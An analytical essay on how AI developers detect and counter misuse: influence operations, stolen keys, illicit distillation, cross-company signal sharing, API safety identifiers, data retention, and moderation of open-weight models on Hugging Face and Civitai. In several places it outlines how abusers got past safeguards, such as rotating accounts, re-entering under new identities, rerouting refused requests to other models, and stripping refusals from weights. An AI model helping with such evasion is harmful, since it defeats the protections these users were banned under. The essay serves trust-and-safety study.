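Explaining a warning or ban matters more when the evidence is private. A user who loses a Facebook post can usually remember it, show it to friends and argue that it was a joke, but a chatbot user may have had hundreds of conversations and no idea which one led to the penalty. OpenAI's new system makes appeals harder by removing the flagged conversation. Taking an illegal request off the screen makes sense, but a survivor of abuse or a worried parent could trigger the same warning and would need the exact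 words to show what they meant. OpenAI should keep a secure copy for any appeal and tell the user which rule it applied.

A person should then read the conversation in context, especially if a classifier made the first decision. Anthropic's 398,000 appeals come to about 2,200 a day. At five minutes each, about 23 people working eight-hour days could read them all.

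## Can AI companies track organised abusers as platforms do?

Banning accounts one at a time does little against people who have spares. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on operations the company had broken up, describes one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts while inventing political news for livestreams. Losing any one of those accounts would have delayed that person by a few minutes.

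Social networks had the same problem with fake accounts, and they learned to investigate a whole group before acting. An investigator starts from one suspicious account, perhaps after a tip from a journalist, and looks for others that share its phone number, device, server or payment card, or that opened in the same week and post the same things in the same order. One shared feature proves little, but several unusual ones are hard to explain by chance. The company then tries to work out from the evidence who is behind the group. It removes all the accounts at once so that the operators can't see the first few disappear and change their habits. Publishing the findings helps other companies look for the same operation on their own services.

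Platforms call this kind of abuse coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which means groups of accounts working together while hiding who runs them or why. A covert campaign breaks the rule even if all the posts are true, but campaigners who openly post the same slogan on the same morning do not.

### One Claude account behind 70 newsrooms

Anthropic followed much the same steps with an account that was rewriting news stories for about 70 websites. The operator had registered their domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025 and ran them all from a single deployment, though they looked like independent local newsrooms in different countries. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other X accounts,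 opened in June and July, commented on the articles.

Anthropic traced the operation to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. It saw signs that somebody with a stake in the Congo conflict was paying, but it couldn't confirm who and found no evidence that a government was in charge. Investigators usually have much better evidence that accounts belong together than of who ordered the work, and the person who benefits isn't always the customer. The Bangladeshi operator's stories all favoured the Awami League, yet Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or funded them.

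Hundreds of fake accounts and sites led back to one Claude account. Similarly, one Claude account was behind a platform that managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X in an operation aimed at Malaysian voters. In both cases, X had a network of accounts to find, while Anthropic had a single customer whose requests could reveal the whole network.

Practitioners had anticipated this. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, researchers mostly from Google held five six-hour workshops between March 2024 and January 2025 with 43 specialists from 15 countries. Each workshop covered one subject: child safety, elections, harassment, scams or violent extremism. Participants in all five worried that one person could now do the work of many. For example, a romance scammer who used to message a few people by hand could use a dashboard to oversee chatbots that message far more. OpenAI's *Disrupting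 malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar real case, in which a fake dating agency targeted young men in Indonesia using both typed prompts and an automated chatbot.

The study is good evidence of what experienced people feared, but not of how common such operations are. It had only one group for each subject, it took place in Google's offices, and the last workshop came before most of the cases that AI companies have since published.

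If one person can run an operation, there may be only one AI account to find and no colleagues whose mistakes could expose it. But banning that account can remove the tool the whole operation depends on.

### A think tank full of copied research

In August 2026 OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts used to write promotional posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) links those posts to a much larger project. It describes the actor, what they did with AI, what they did elsewhere, and the impact, in a format that platform investigators would recognise.

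**The actor** was very likely in Russia. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian, used VPNs because OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there, and told the chatbot to remove any linguistic clue that they were Russian. LinkedIn or Substack would have received only the finished English comment.

The operators used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" that claimed to be based in Israel. The posts appeared on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. One operator also wrote German posts for a Telegram channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), which attacked Ukraine, the EU and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen Telegram channels about Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian.

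The operation also had a website that ChatGPT had not written, so OpenAI had to examine it much as an outside researcher would. Of the 36 articles it sampled, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The site credited a piece on migration to an Australian professor of food science. Another article referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans called that government the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* is a Slavic word for traffic light, so somebody had probably machine-translated a Slavic text. The institute also published a "sovereignty index" that cast Russia in a favourable light.

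OpenAI found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. It couldn't determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

The impact seems to have been small. Most posts got few views, and the institute's own accounts had few subscribers, although the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

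### How far did it spread?

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised in 2020. He later investigated such operations at Meta and then OpenAI. Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* sets out six categories based on how many platforms and communities an operation reaches and who amplifies it. Nimmo wanted researchers to be able to compare operations as they discovered them, using evidence that others could check.

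| Category | How far the operation has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Batches of 50 tweets praising a Kenyan minister |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | The 70 invented newsrooms |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The International Burke Institute |
| Four | Mainstream media carry it | Russian talking points on a radio station in the Central African Republic |
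| Five | Celebrities or politicians amplify it | – |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | – |

OpenAI put the institute at the lower end of Category Three. That rating depends heavily on the Telegram channels, but only some of them ever mentioned the institute, and follower counts can include fake accounts. Without those channels, the campaign would look more like Category Two.

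Of the eight influence operations that Anthropic rated, only the radio campaign reached Four. Its operators already had use of the station, so they didn't have to win over any editors. According to the research project All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary company Wagner had created and funded the station.

The scale lets analysts judge an operation without measuring changes in people's behaviour, which is very hard. But *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper, argues that the scale suits operations meant to go viral and is less useful for others.

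In one of Anthropic's cases, people linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist. They then used it to hold live conversations in his name with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an impersonator. They also built psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran from nearly 52,000 messages. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two because it stayed largely within the group's own channels. That rating reflects the size of the audience, which was hardly the main danger to someone in Iran who had confided in the impersonator.

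In another case, an operator working for officials of the United Arab Emirates wrote testimony for two supposedly independent speakers at the UN Human Rights Council. Such testimony needs to reach only the diplomats in the room. Anthropic writes in its overview that the testimony was delivered in a live session, but in the case study it writes that it couldn't confirm this.

### What an AI company sees, and what it misses

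An AI company may see an influence operation being planned, whereas a social network usually discovers it once the posts are circulating. In the Central African case, the operator had Claude draft contracts that required radio staff to be loyal to the president and to Russia. Claude also wrote criteria for scoring their articles and a three-strike procedure for dismissing them. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes other operators who asked ChatGPT to polish internal work reports and write code for logging in to several social networks automatically.

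These requests can reveal intent, which platforms mostly have to infer from timing and shared devices. The Bangladeshi operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Iranian propagandists hid their location behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers but told Claude which state institutions they worked for.

Instructions can also link accounts that share no device or address. The people behind the false activist didn't share account infrastructure or visibly coordinate, but they worked through a common AI agent. Its memory files listed banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection, and Anthropic found the same instructions in every workspace.

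Similar prompts are weaker evidence that accounts belong to one network than they seem, though. One influence operator was preparing a course to teach the method to others, and several hackers used attack software that anyone can download. Two strangers who took the same course would write similar prompts, and an investigator who treated them as one network could publicly name the wrong organisation.

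Once the operators publish, platforms can see more of the operation than the AI company can. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't observe an operation after it goes live and then depends on public reporting and data from other companies. It found videos that matched the Bangladeshi operator's output but couldn't trace all of that output to the channels that published it. In the Malaysian case, a dashboard showed millions of likes and views for one official's account, but the figures came from the operator's own software, and a firm selling political influence has an incentive to inflate them.

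Even the planning may be split between companies. Claude couldn't make pictures, so the Bangladeshi operator had it write 1,500 image prompts, probably for another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly finding operators who used several models. Each company then sees only part of the operation, which may look innocent on its own.

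### When the attacker is using a victim's account

Anthropic's report describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding money not to publish it. One French-speaking operator used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search their code for passwords and keys that developers had left inside.

Another affiliate used AI agents to do nearly all the work in its attacks. It broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. In about 34 hours, the affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which let software into an account without a password, from over 40 organisations.

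The thieves also stole AI keys, the codes that a business's software uses to access a model, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The AI company would see traffic from a paying customer with a clean record, and banning that customer would punish a victim. Platforms have the same problem with hijacked accounts, but friends often notice strange posts on a hijacked Facebook profile. Other users can't see the prompts sent with a stolen key, and the key's owner may learn of them only from the bill.

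Investigating a network of abusers is also slow compared with these attacks. In one break-in, the attackers went from first access to bulk theft in only hours. Mapping the group afterwards can help prevent the next attack and give the police leads, but stopping the theft itself depends on classifiers that act during the session.

### Requests that only matter together

Some abuse contains no request that a classifier could reasonably block. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude to find suppliers, draft price requests and fill in tender documents. Together, the requests revealed a scheme to route European equipment to Russia through intermediaries in China, and the manager's briefings to his director openly described it as a way around European trade controls. Anthropic says such cases are particularly hard to identify because each request looks mundane.

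Illicit distillation is the same problem on a much larger scale. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. It becomes abuse when a competitor secretly collects the answers against the developer's terms. Anthropic treats illicit distillation as one of seven areas of misuse, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons.

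Suppose a competitor wants 10 million answers from a chatbot. One account asking for them all would stand out. If the competitor spreads the questions over 20,000 accounts for 30 days, each account asks about 17 a day, as a keen student might. The questions might be ordinary maths problems and coding exercises, all safe to answer.

Evidence of organised abuse comes from what the accounts have in common. They may have been opened in batches and paid for with related cards, and their questions may follow one template and together cover a whole subject without overlapping. But a university that set thousands of students the same kind of exercise would produce some of the same signs, so a developer needs several independent links before it bans anyone.

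Social networks face a version of this in scraping, where many accounts each view a normal number of profiles and together copy much of the site. The AI company is the main victim of distillation, so it has a stronger commercial reason to investigate than when the victims are Congolese newspaper readers.

### Sharing what each company knows

AI companies can see an operation being prepared and platforms can see it spread, so each has evidence the other needs. Anthropic found the Kenyan user who was writing tweets with its model only because OpenAI passed on a tip about someone who had returned to ChatGPT after being removed.

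The Tech Coalition's Lantern programme, which focuses on child protection, is the most developed system for passing on such tips. Members share signals, such as an account name, a web address or a pattern of behaviour, and other members check them against their own services. If a gaming company bans a man for grooming, a messaging app might find that he has an account there too. OpenAI joined in November 2026, too recently to appear in any results.

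According to Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report*, the programme had 31 participants, made up of 28 technology companies and three financial institutions. Only 23 of them met the programme's criteria for taking an active part, though that was nearly twice as many as the year before. Participants shared almost a million signals in 2025, which contributed to action against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content.

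The number of accounts members act against has not grown with the number of signals they share. In 2024 members shared almost 300,000 signals and acted against more than 100,000 accounts, according to Tech Coalition's *2024 Annual Report*. A year later they shared more than three times as many signals and acted against fewer than a third as many accounts. There may be a harmless reason, such as more of the signals being web addresses or several companies reporting the same people. But the figures would look the same if members were sharing more material that nobody could use, as happened with Amazon's reports to NCMEC.

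The more than 350,000 enforcement actions highlighted in Tech Coalition's *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* (2026) are the total since Lantern began. Only about 77,000 of them were taken in 2025.

Privacy is a serious concern because a signal can follow a person from one service to another. *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program*, which the coalition commissioned from the consultancy BSR when the exchange was new, examines the program's risks. Signals can include someone's name, date of birth and contact details, and they may concern a "potential" case as well as an actual one. BSR explains that members are expected to review each signal by hand and confirm a breach of their own rules before they act.

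That is an important protection, but it works differently for a chatbot. OpenAI might have to read someone's private conversations to check a signal, because another company suspects them. A false accusation could do more harm when banks are involved, since the person could lose access to money as well as to an app. Three financial institutions joined in 2025, and Tech Coalition's *2025 Year in review* says other eligible American institutions can now apply.

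BSR recommended quality checks on signals, an advisory board, and exploring outside audits and researcher access once the programme had matured. As of Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*, Lantern was still closed to researchers, charities, police and governments. Excluding police limits the spread of unproven suspicions, but without access for researchers it is hard to measure independently how many signals are wrong.

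For terrorism, companies have GIFCT's shared database, which held over 2.3 million file fingerprints in early 2024, according to *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*. These fingerprints do little to help a chatbot company identify a person who asks for propaganda.

AI developers have their own body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. Anthropic doesn't say whether OpenAI's Kenyan tip came through the forum.

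The specialists in the Google workshops wanted companies to go much further and share signals in real time. For scams, they also wanted banks, phone companies, charities and the police to take part. One complained that good work was going on everywhere "in silos". A wider exchange would catch more organised criminals, especially those who use one service to find victims and another to take their money. It would also need a way for a company to withdraw a bad signal and for the person affected to challenge it.

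### Does a ban end the operation?

Almost everything the public knows about these operations comes from the companies that found them, and those companies choose which operations to describe. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel, not typical misuse. An earlier Anthropic analysis covered 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* quotes the company as saying these were the accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment.

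This kind of selection over-represents careless offenders. The French-speaking thief left the address of his own server exposed, and the Iranian propagandists named their employers. Someone who splits the work between several models, says nothing about their purpose and runs the sensitive parts on their own computer is much less likely to appear in a report. The published cases are therefore examples of what AI companies can find, and can't be used to estimate what share of organised abuse they catch.

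A ban may also stop an operation only briefly. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of researchers, some linked to military institutions, access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The platform routed its traffic through the United States and used a service that doesn't retain conversations. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researchers meant harm.

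Anthropic banned the accounts, helped take down the relays and warned other AI companies and governments. The platform's operator regained access within days, and within weeks was building the platform from ordinary consumer subscriptions taken out under new identities. When Claude refused a request, the platform could also send it to a competitor's model.

Influence operations also come back after being banned. OpenAI (2025) describes a Russia-linked operation that it had exposed the year before. The operators had moved towards short videos and were using more AI tools, but they hadn't found much of an audience. Their main Africa-focused account on X had just 172 followers.

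This makes it hard to credit a ban with preventing harm. Anthropic says it disrupted the 70 newsrooms "early", before they could build a real audience, but they had already published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic may well have acted in time, but it also observes that most influence operations never attract many real readers, with or without a ban.

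## Who can enforce the rules when someone else runs the model?

The platform behind the virus request stood between Anthropic and the people typing, as many respectable businesses do. A tutoring app or a bank's help desk may send every question to a model that belongs to OpenAI or Anthropic, and the person asking may never know. With an open-weight model, there may be no company between the user and the model.

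| | Developer's own app | Another company's product, built on the developer's API | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the prompts | Developer | Both, though the developer may keep no copy | Whoever runs it |
| Who knows the user | Developer | The other company; the developer may get only a code | Whoever runs it, often the user |
| Who can refuse | Developer | Both | The model, until somebody removes its refusals |
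| Who can ban | Developer | The company bans users; the developer can block a code or the whole company | Nobody, unless someone runs it as a service |
| Who can report | Developer | Both, but often only the company can name the user | Anyone who comes across the output |

Facebook has all of these powers over a post, and a chatbot developer has them in its own app. But when another business is involved, the developer can best see what its model is doing, while the business has the user's name.

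### One bad user in a tutoring app

Suppose a tutoring app with 50,000 students runs on one of OpenAI's models, and one student starts asking how to grow a dangerous bacterium. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, recommends attaching a safety identifier to every request, which is a code that stays the same for each user. The app can make the code by running the student's email address through a cryptographic hash, so OpenAI can link one student's requests without receiving the address. But anyone with a list of addresses could hash them all and look for a match, so hashing a random account number protects the student better.

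If OpenAI suspects the student, it may delay each answer while it runs more checks. After a clear violation, it blocks the student's identifier, so the student's requests return an error while the other 49,999 students are unaffected. The app has to stop the student from opening another account, which would usually come with a new identifier. OpenAI says it can't currently unblock an identifier, so a student blocked by mistake needs a new one from the app. A new identifier would also restore access for a student who did break the rules.

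If an app that sends no user identifiers repeatedly makes high-risk requests, OpenAI returns errors and emails a warning. If the requests continue beyond a set period, usually seven days, the app loses access to the model for all its users. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a similar system for suspected hacking. After human review and warnings, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation or, if it has identifiers, just the user concerned.

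When OpenAI detects that a developer's user has tried to upload or generate CSAM, it tells the developer and gives them a chance to ban that user. OpenAI bans developers that let a pattern of abuse continue. This is in effect a strike system for businesses, and it should work better than strikes against people who chat in private, because a business with paying customers and a product built around one model can't quickly switch to a new account.

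Identifiers are voluntary, which limits their usefulness. OpenAI recommends them, and Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* leaves the choice to the developer. Developers who care least about abuse are probably the least likely to send them. A dishonest developer could also attach a new identifier to every request, so that one persistent abuser looks like many people making one request each, although OpenAI would still see the app's total.

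Blocked users may be able to get back in even when an app's developer is honest. For visitors who haven't logged in, OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* suggests using a session ID, so a block may last only until the visitor starts a new session. A student blocked in one app can also try another app built on the same model, where they will probably have a different code. Requiring identifiers would fix neither problem, but it would place very little burden on honest developers. Some of the infrastructure already exists. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how that company, which passes requests from apps to several AI developers, can forward the codes to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

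### Who files the report?

Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* makes businesses responsible for safeguards in their own products, because they control the design, the users and the flow of content. This division of responsibility suits Anthropic, but it is also sensible. If a student uploads an abusive picture to a tutoring app that uses OpenAI's model, OpenAI may have the picture and a code for the student, while the app may have the student's name, email address and IP address. A report from OpenAI alone could be as hard to act on as xAI's early reports.

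OpenAI's child safety guide tells developers to register with NCMEC, keep usable records, and write down who reviews reports, who handles urgent cases and who can decide on a penalty. Social networks have whole departments for these jobs, but an app may have three employees, none of whom has ever handled a CSAM report.

Outsiders have little information about how well this works. Between April 2024 and March 2025, Anthropic detected and reported 859 known abuse images that users had uploaded to its own services. Its third-party partners ran their own screening, so the figure excludes anything they found or missed.

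### When the developer keeps no record

OpenAI normally keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Some customers, such as banks and hospitals, can't easily let another company store their data. OpenAI can approve them for zero data retention, which means it discards the content of each request after processing it. The customer then becomes responsible for its users' behaviour and for any moderation or reporting that the law requires. Even for these customers, OpenAI still keeps any uploaded image that a classifier flags as possible CSAM, so that a person can review it.

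A developer that keeps no record of requests can still run automated checks on each one as it arrives, but it can't compare requests made on different days. Investigators use such comparisons to find stolen keys, networks of accounts, and harmful tasks split into harmless-looking requests.

Anthropic responded in June 2026 by requiring at least 30 days of data retention for its strongest models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the rule wherever customers get the models, including through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon's service lists Claude Fable 5 as unavailable until the customer agrees to share data with Anthropic.

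Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's rule with Private Safety Processing, a system OpenAI was testing in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that software looks for patterns across related requests, while the content stays in the customer's own storage or under encryption keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of a problem but can't read the conversation. Anthropic then announced a similar system, and in the meantime it is letting eligible customers use its strongest models with zero retention.

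Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that flags will go directly to the customer, whose staff will review them. For a bank with a stolen key or a rogue employee, this is probably better than review by Anthropic, because the bank knows who should be using the account. It is much worse if the customer is misusing the model, because the people responsible would receive the flags. OpenAI can at least decide on a penalty from the category and severity score it receives, but it can't use them to tell a crime novel from a plan for a real crime or to identify a target for the police. Someone at the customer would have to read the conversation and decide whether to report it.

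### What survives a download

When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it themselves, the developer can't log or filter their requests or ban them from using it, because the requests don't pass through the developer's servers. The image generator Stable Diffusion comes with a checker that returns an error if a picture looks sexually explicit, but the checker is separate software that people running their own copy can leave out.

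When a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, that training stays in the weights when someone else downloads them. But people have learned to remove it, and they share the modified models. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that someone has removed the safeguards.

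Leaving harmful material out of the training data should last longer, because users can't unlock abilities the model never had. But users can add those abilities with further training, usually through a LoRA, a small add-on file that adjusts an existing model, for example to draw one particular actress. The study *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that 80% of the models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, were LoRAs. It also linked a sharp rise in deepfake models on Civitai and Hugging Face in August 2024 to the release that month of Flux, a new image model that people could adapt.

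Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer fully enforce its rules for using the model. OpenAI can correct a bad rule in ChatGPT, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Testing before release is therefore more important for open-weight models than for a hosted chatbot, and the tests need to cover what the model does after someone has tried to remove its safeguards.

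### Why release models at all?

The developer's lack of control is also the main attraction for many users. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines and never send a patient's notes to an AI company, which protects privacy better than any retention agreement. A university can study how the model works, adapt it to a language the developer neglected, and keep using it after the developer withdraws it.

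Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, used OpenAI's models to sort requests on Civitai, but the models refused to process the most explicit pictures. The researchers had to rely on the text of those requests, and they recommend that future studies consider locally run models, partly to protect the people pictured. AI Forensics used an open-weight model to classify abusive prompts, so staff did not have to read most of them.

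These benefits are real, but they don't require every model to be open. Keeping a hospital's notes private is a good reason to release a capable language model, but it does little to justify releasing an image editor that will undress anyone in a photograph. Weaker enforcement also harms people who had no say in the release, such as a woman whose photograph is edited this way.

### A model is an uploaded file

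Ordinary moderation becomes possible again when somebody shares a model on a website. The site hosts the file under an account, with a name and a description, and can remove it, hide it from search or ban the uploader, much as TikTok can with a video.

A model file is harder to judge than a video because a moderator has to run the model to find out what it does, and one test may miss the harmful use. Gorwa and Veale argue in *Moderating model marketplaces* (2023) that a model is both content and a tool. It may reproduce material from its training data, and people can also use it to make things its uploader never imagined.

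When GPT-4chan was uploaded to Hugging Face in 2022, the company had no content policy that covered it. The model's creator had let it post more than 30,000 messages on the far-right board it was trained on. Before staff blocked the model, Hugging Face's chief executive proposed keeping the download available, but adding more warnings and removing the page where visitors could try it. One user objected to the block because "a model is a tool", and this one could help researchers detect hate speech as well as help people produce it. The chief executive's compromise was a useful idea because it would have kept the model available to specialists while making it harder for everyone else to use.

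Hugging Face now prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent, and any sexual content involving minors. In July 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin tested how well the company enforces these rules in Spaces, the web pages where people can try models without installing anything (*Unmoderated by Design*, AI Forensics, 2026). They had a language model read the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% showed any check on the output, and none checked what users sent in. They also gave nine leading image-editing models an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman with one plain request to undress her, and seven did.

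They then set up image-editing Spaces of their own, which returned an error message instead of a picture, and collected a week of requests.

| What people asked for | Share |
|---|---|
| Sexual requests, out of 1,081 | 73% |
| Of the sexual requests: undressing or sexualising a person in the picture | 83% |
| Of the sexual requests: targeting a minor | 6.7%, or roughly 50 requests |

Bouchaud and Semenzin consider the 73% a lower bound because they didn't advertise the Spaces as sexual. But the figure could also be too high. They removed duplicates but didn't record who sent each request, so a man who kept getting errors and sent ten differently worded requests would count ten times. People requesting harmless edits might have given up after one error. The experiment shows that demand exists, but not that three quarters of users want this.

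Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' safeguards and said it couldn't technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole site. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan asked the company to explain those limits. France's high commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission and French authorities, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

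Hugging Face hosts and ranks Spaces, and the researchers found their examples among the most-liked and highest-ranked. It could refuse to list image editors prominently until their developers add a check, as TikTok keeps some videos out of its main feed. That wouldn't require it to filter every prompt, which may well be difficult across 1.5 million Spaces with different code.

### Civitai's rules, and where the models went

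Civitai lets users offer small payments, called bounties, for pictures or models they want. Ghosh and colleagues examined 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025 and found 323 requests for deepfakes of real people, 289 of them women. Civitai puts a notice on some bounty pages that it allows only work-safe images of real people. The notice was missing from 41.7% of the explicit deepfake requests.

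That percentage represents only ten of 24 requests, so it is an unreliable measure of how often Civitai's system fails. The other 14 are arguably more embarrassing, because each asked for explicit material on a page that displayed the rule against it. Civitai banned all bounties for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues found them on the site afterwards.

The study also suggests that account penalties could help here. A fifth of the users who requested deepfakes posted about 56% of the requests. These people need a public page and other users willing to make the deepfakes, so they have more to lose from a ban than someone who runs a model on their own laptop.

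Civitai extended its ban to all models of real people in May 2025. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited new laws and pressure from payment processors. Another site, Tensor.Art, restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Payment companies can act quickly because a site that can't take money may not survive. But they aren't accountable to the site's users, and a broad rule from a card company can remove legal erotic art along with abuse. App stores have similar power over "nudify" apps on phones, but not over websites or downloaded files.

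Civitai gave uploaders some time before removing their models, and users organised to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how more than 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that they were still there more than a week after that report.

Civitai could have used an existing platform method and shared fingerprints of the banned files, so that Hugging Face could block exact copies as they arrived. Uploaders would soon learn to alter a file slightly to avoid the block, and PDQ can't catch altered files because it compares pictures, not model weights. But thousands of people moving an archive in a hurry would probably have uploaded many files unchanged.

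### When the output reaches a social network

Pictures made with a downloaded model often end up as ordinary social media posts. For *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected the published policies of 40 popular social platforms between April and June 2025. Of these platforms, 27 had explicit rules for AI-generated posts, while the other 13 covered them by default under their general rules.

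| What the platform does | Platforms, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Applies its existing rules to AI-generated posts | 25 |
| Requires or encourages disclosure, or adds labels | 18 |
| Helps users recognise or control AI-generated material | 17 |
| Limits what its own AI tools make or how people share it | 14 |
| Limits earning money from AI-generated material | 6 |
| Adds restrictions on AI-generated posts that break no other rule | 5 |

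Most platforms have therefore extended their existing rules, as Fisher and colleagues recommend. SoundCloud, for example, added AI to its ban on impersonation. Fisher and colleagues support labels but don't expect much from them, because people who want to deceive won't add them, and a labelled picture can still humiliate somebody.

Labels also depend on a definition of AI content, and only nine platforms gave one. TikTok counts anything that AI has generated or modified, while the art site Pixiv counts only work that AI made entirely or mostly. An illustrator who used AI to fix the sky in a painting would need the label on TikTok but not on Pixiv. Gao and colleagues studied the platforms' written policies, not their enforcement, and some of the policies have probably changed since mid-2025.

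How an image was made can still matter as evidence. To enforce a rule against non-consensual intimate images, moderators normally need some sign that the person shown didn't agree, and a realistic fake may contain none. After Meta left up one such post, the Oversight Board ordered its removal and told Meta to treat AI-generated sexualised impersonation as a sign of missing consent. The Board also wants friends and relatives with verified accounts to be able to report these posts on the victim's behalf.

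## What should an AI company's transparency report count?

Anyone can read a company's rules, but outsiders learn how well it enforces them mostly from its own transparency reports. Social networks have settled on a few standard measures for these reports. All of them have known weaknesses even there, and some become meaningless in a private chat with an AI.

### How platform numbers can mislead

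Removals are the easiest of the standard measures to count but the hardest to interpret. In a report under the EU's code on disinformation, Meta (2026) said it acted against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. Over the same period, its estimate of fake accounts rose from about 4% of daily active people to 5%. Although Meta acted against over 50% more accounts, the problem was, if anything, slightly worse.

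The share of known violations that a company found before anyone reported them has a different weakness. Meta's figure of 92% for scam advertisements leaves out those that Meta missed and nobody reported. The share also rises when reporting is difficult.

Prevalence is better because it includes harmful content that the company failed to catch. Meta measures it by labelling a sample of content for violations, so the result depends on the labelling. In March 2026 Meta reported that the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram had gone from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter. It attributed the apparent increase to better training for reviewers and changes to how they work. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) and *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) contain similar explanations for earlier increases.

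In the first half of 2026, the reported prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits its use of language models to close gaps in enforcement. But in March it had said that it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. Some of the fall could come from the new way of measuring, and readers can't tell how much.

Appeals reveal only the mistakes that somebody contests. To give a fuller picture, Meta began publishing its precision in 2025, meaning the share of its enforcement actions that were correct. But a company can raise its precision by acting only on the most obvious cases. Suppose 1,000 posts on a site break the rules. If the company removes 100 posts and is right about 99 of them, its precision is 99%, but 901 posts that break the rules are still up. Social Media Today argues that Meta lets through harmful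 content its systems could catch and then presents the result as a success.

### When nobody has posted anything

A chatbot company could truthfully say that, of the harmful answers it blocked, it found nearly all before anyone reported them. That figure would be worthless, because nobody outside the company could have seen or reported those answers.

Blocked answers are the nearest equivalent to removed posts, but no user saw them, so counting them doesn't measure harm. A fall in blocks can be an improvement, as it was when the thinking mode of OpenAI's image generator produced less for the filters to block. A rise in refusals is just as ambiguous, because the company may be refusing more people who want to poison someone or more nurses with questions about doses.

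A rise in reports to NCMEC can mean more abuse, more users or better detection, although these reports look more solid because they have to come from something the company found. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and sent 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Between those periods, it added a classifier for new abuse images and switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports.

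The classifier produced 2,018 of the later reports, so it explains only a small part of the increase. Hash matching alone produced 12,614, roughly 20 times the earlier total. Claude may have gained many more users, Anthropic may have scanned more of their uploads, or more people may have uploaded abuse images. The published figures are consistent with any of these explanations, much as Amazon's reports about training data were consistent with a story about a flood of AI-made images.

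### The same quarter with four different results

Prevalence is the social media metric that carries over best, but an AI company has to decide what to divide by. A social network can divide by views, while a chatbot company could use conversations, users or the number of people who asked for something harmful, and its choice can change the result.

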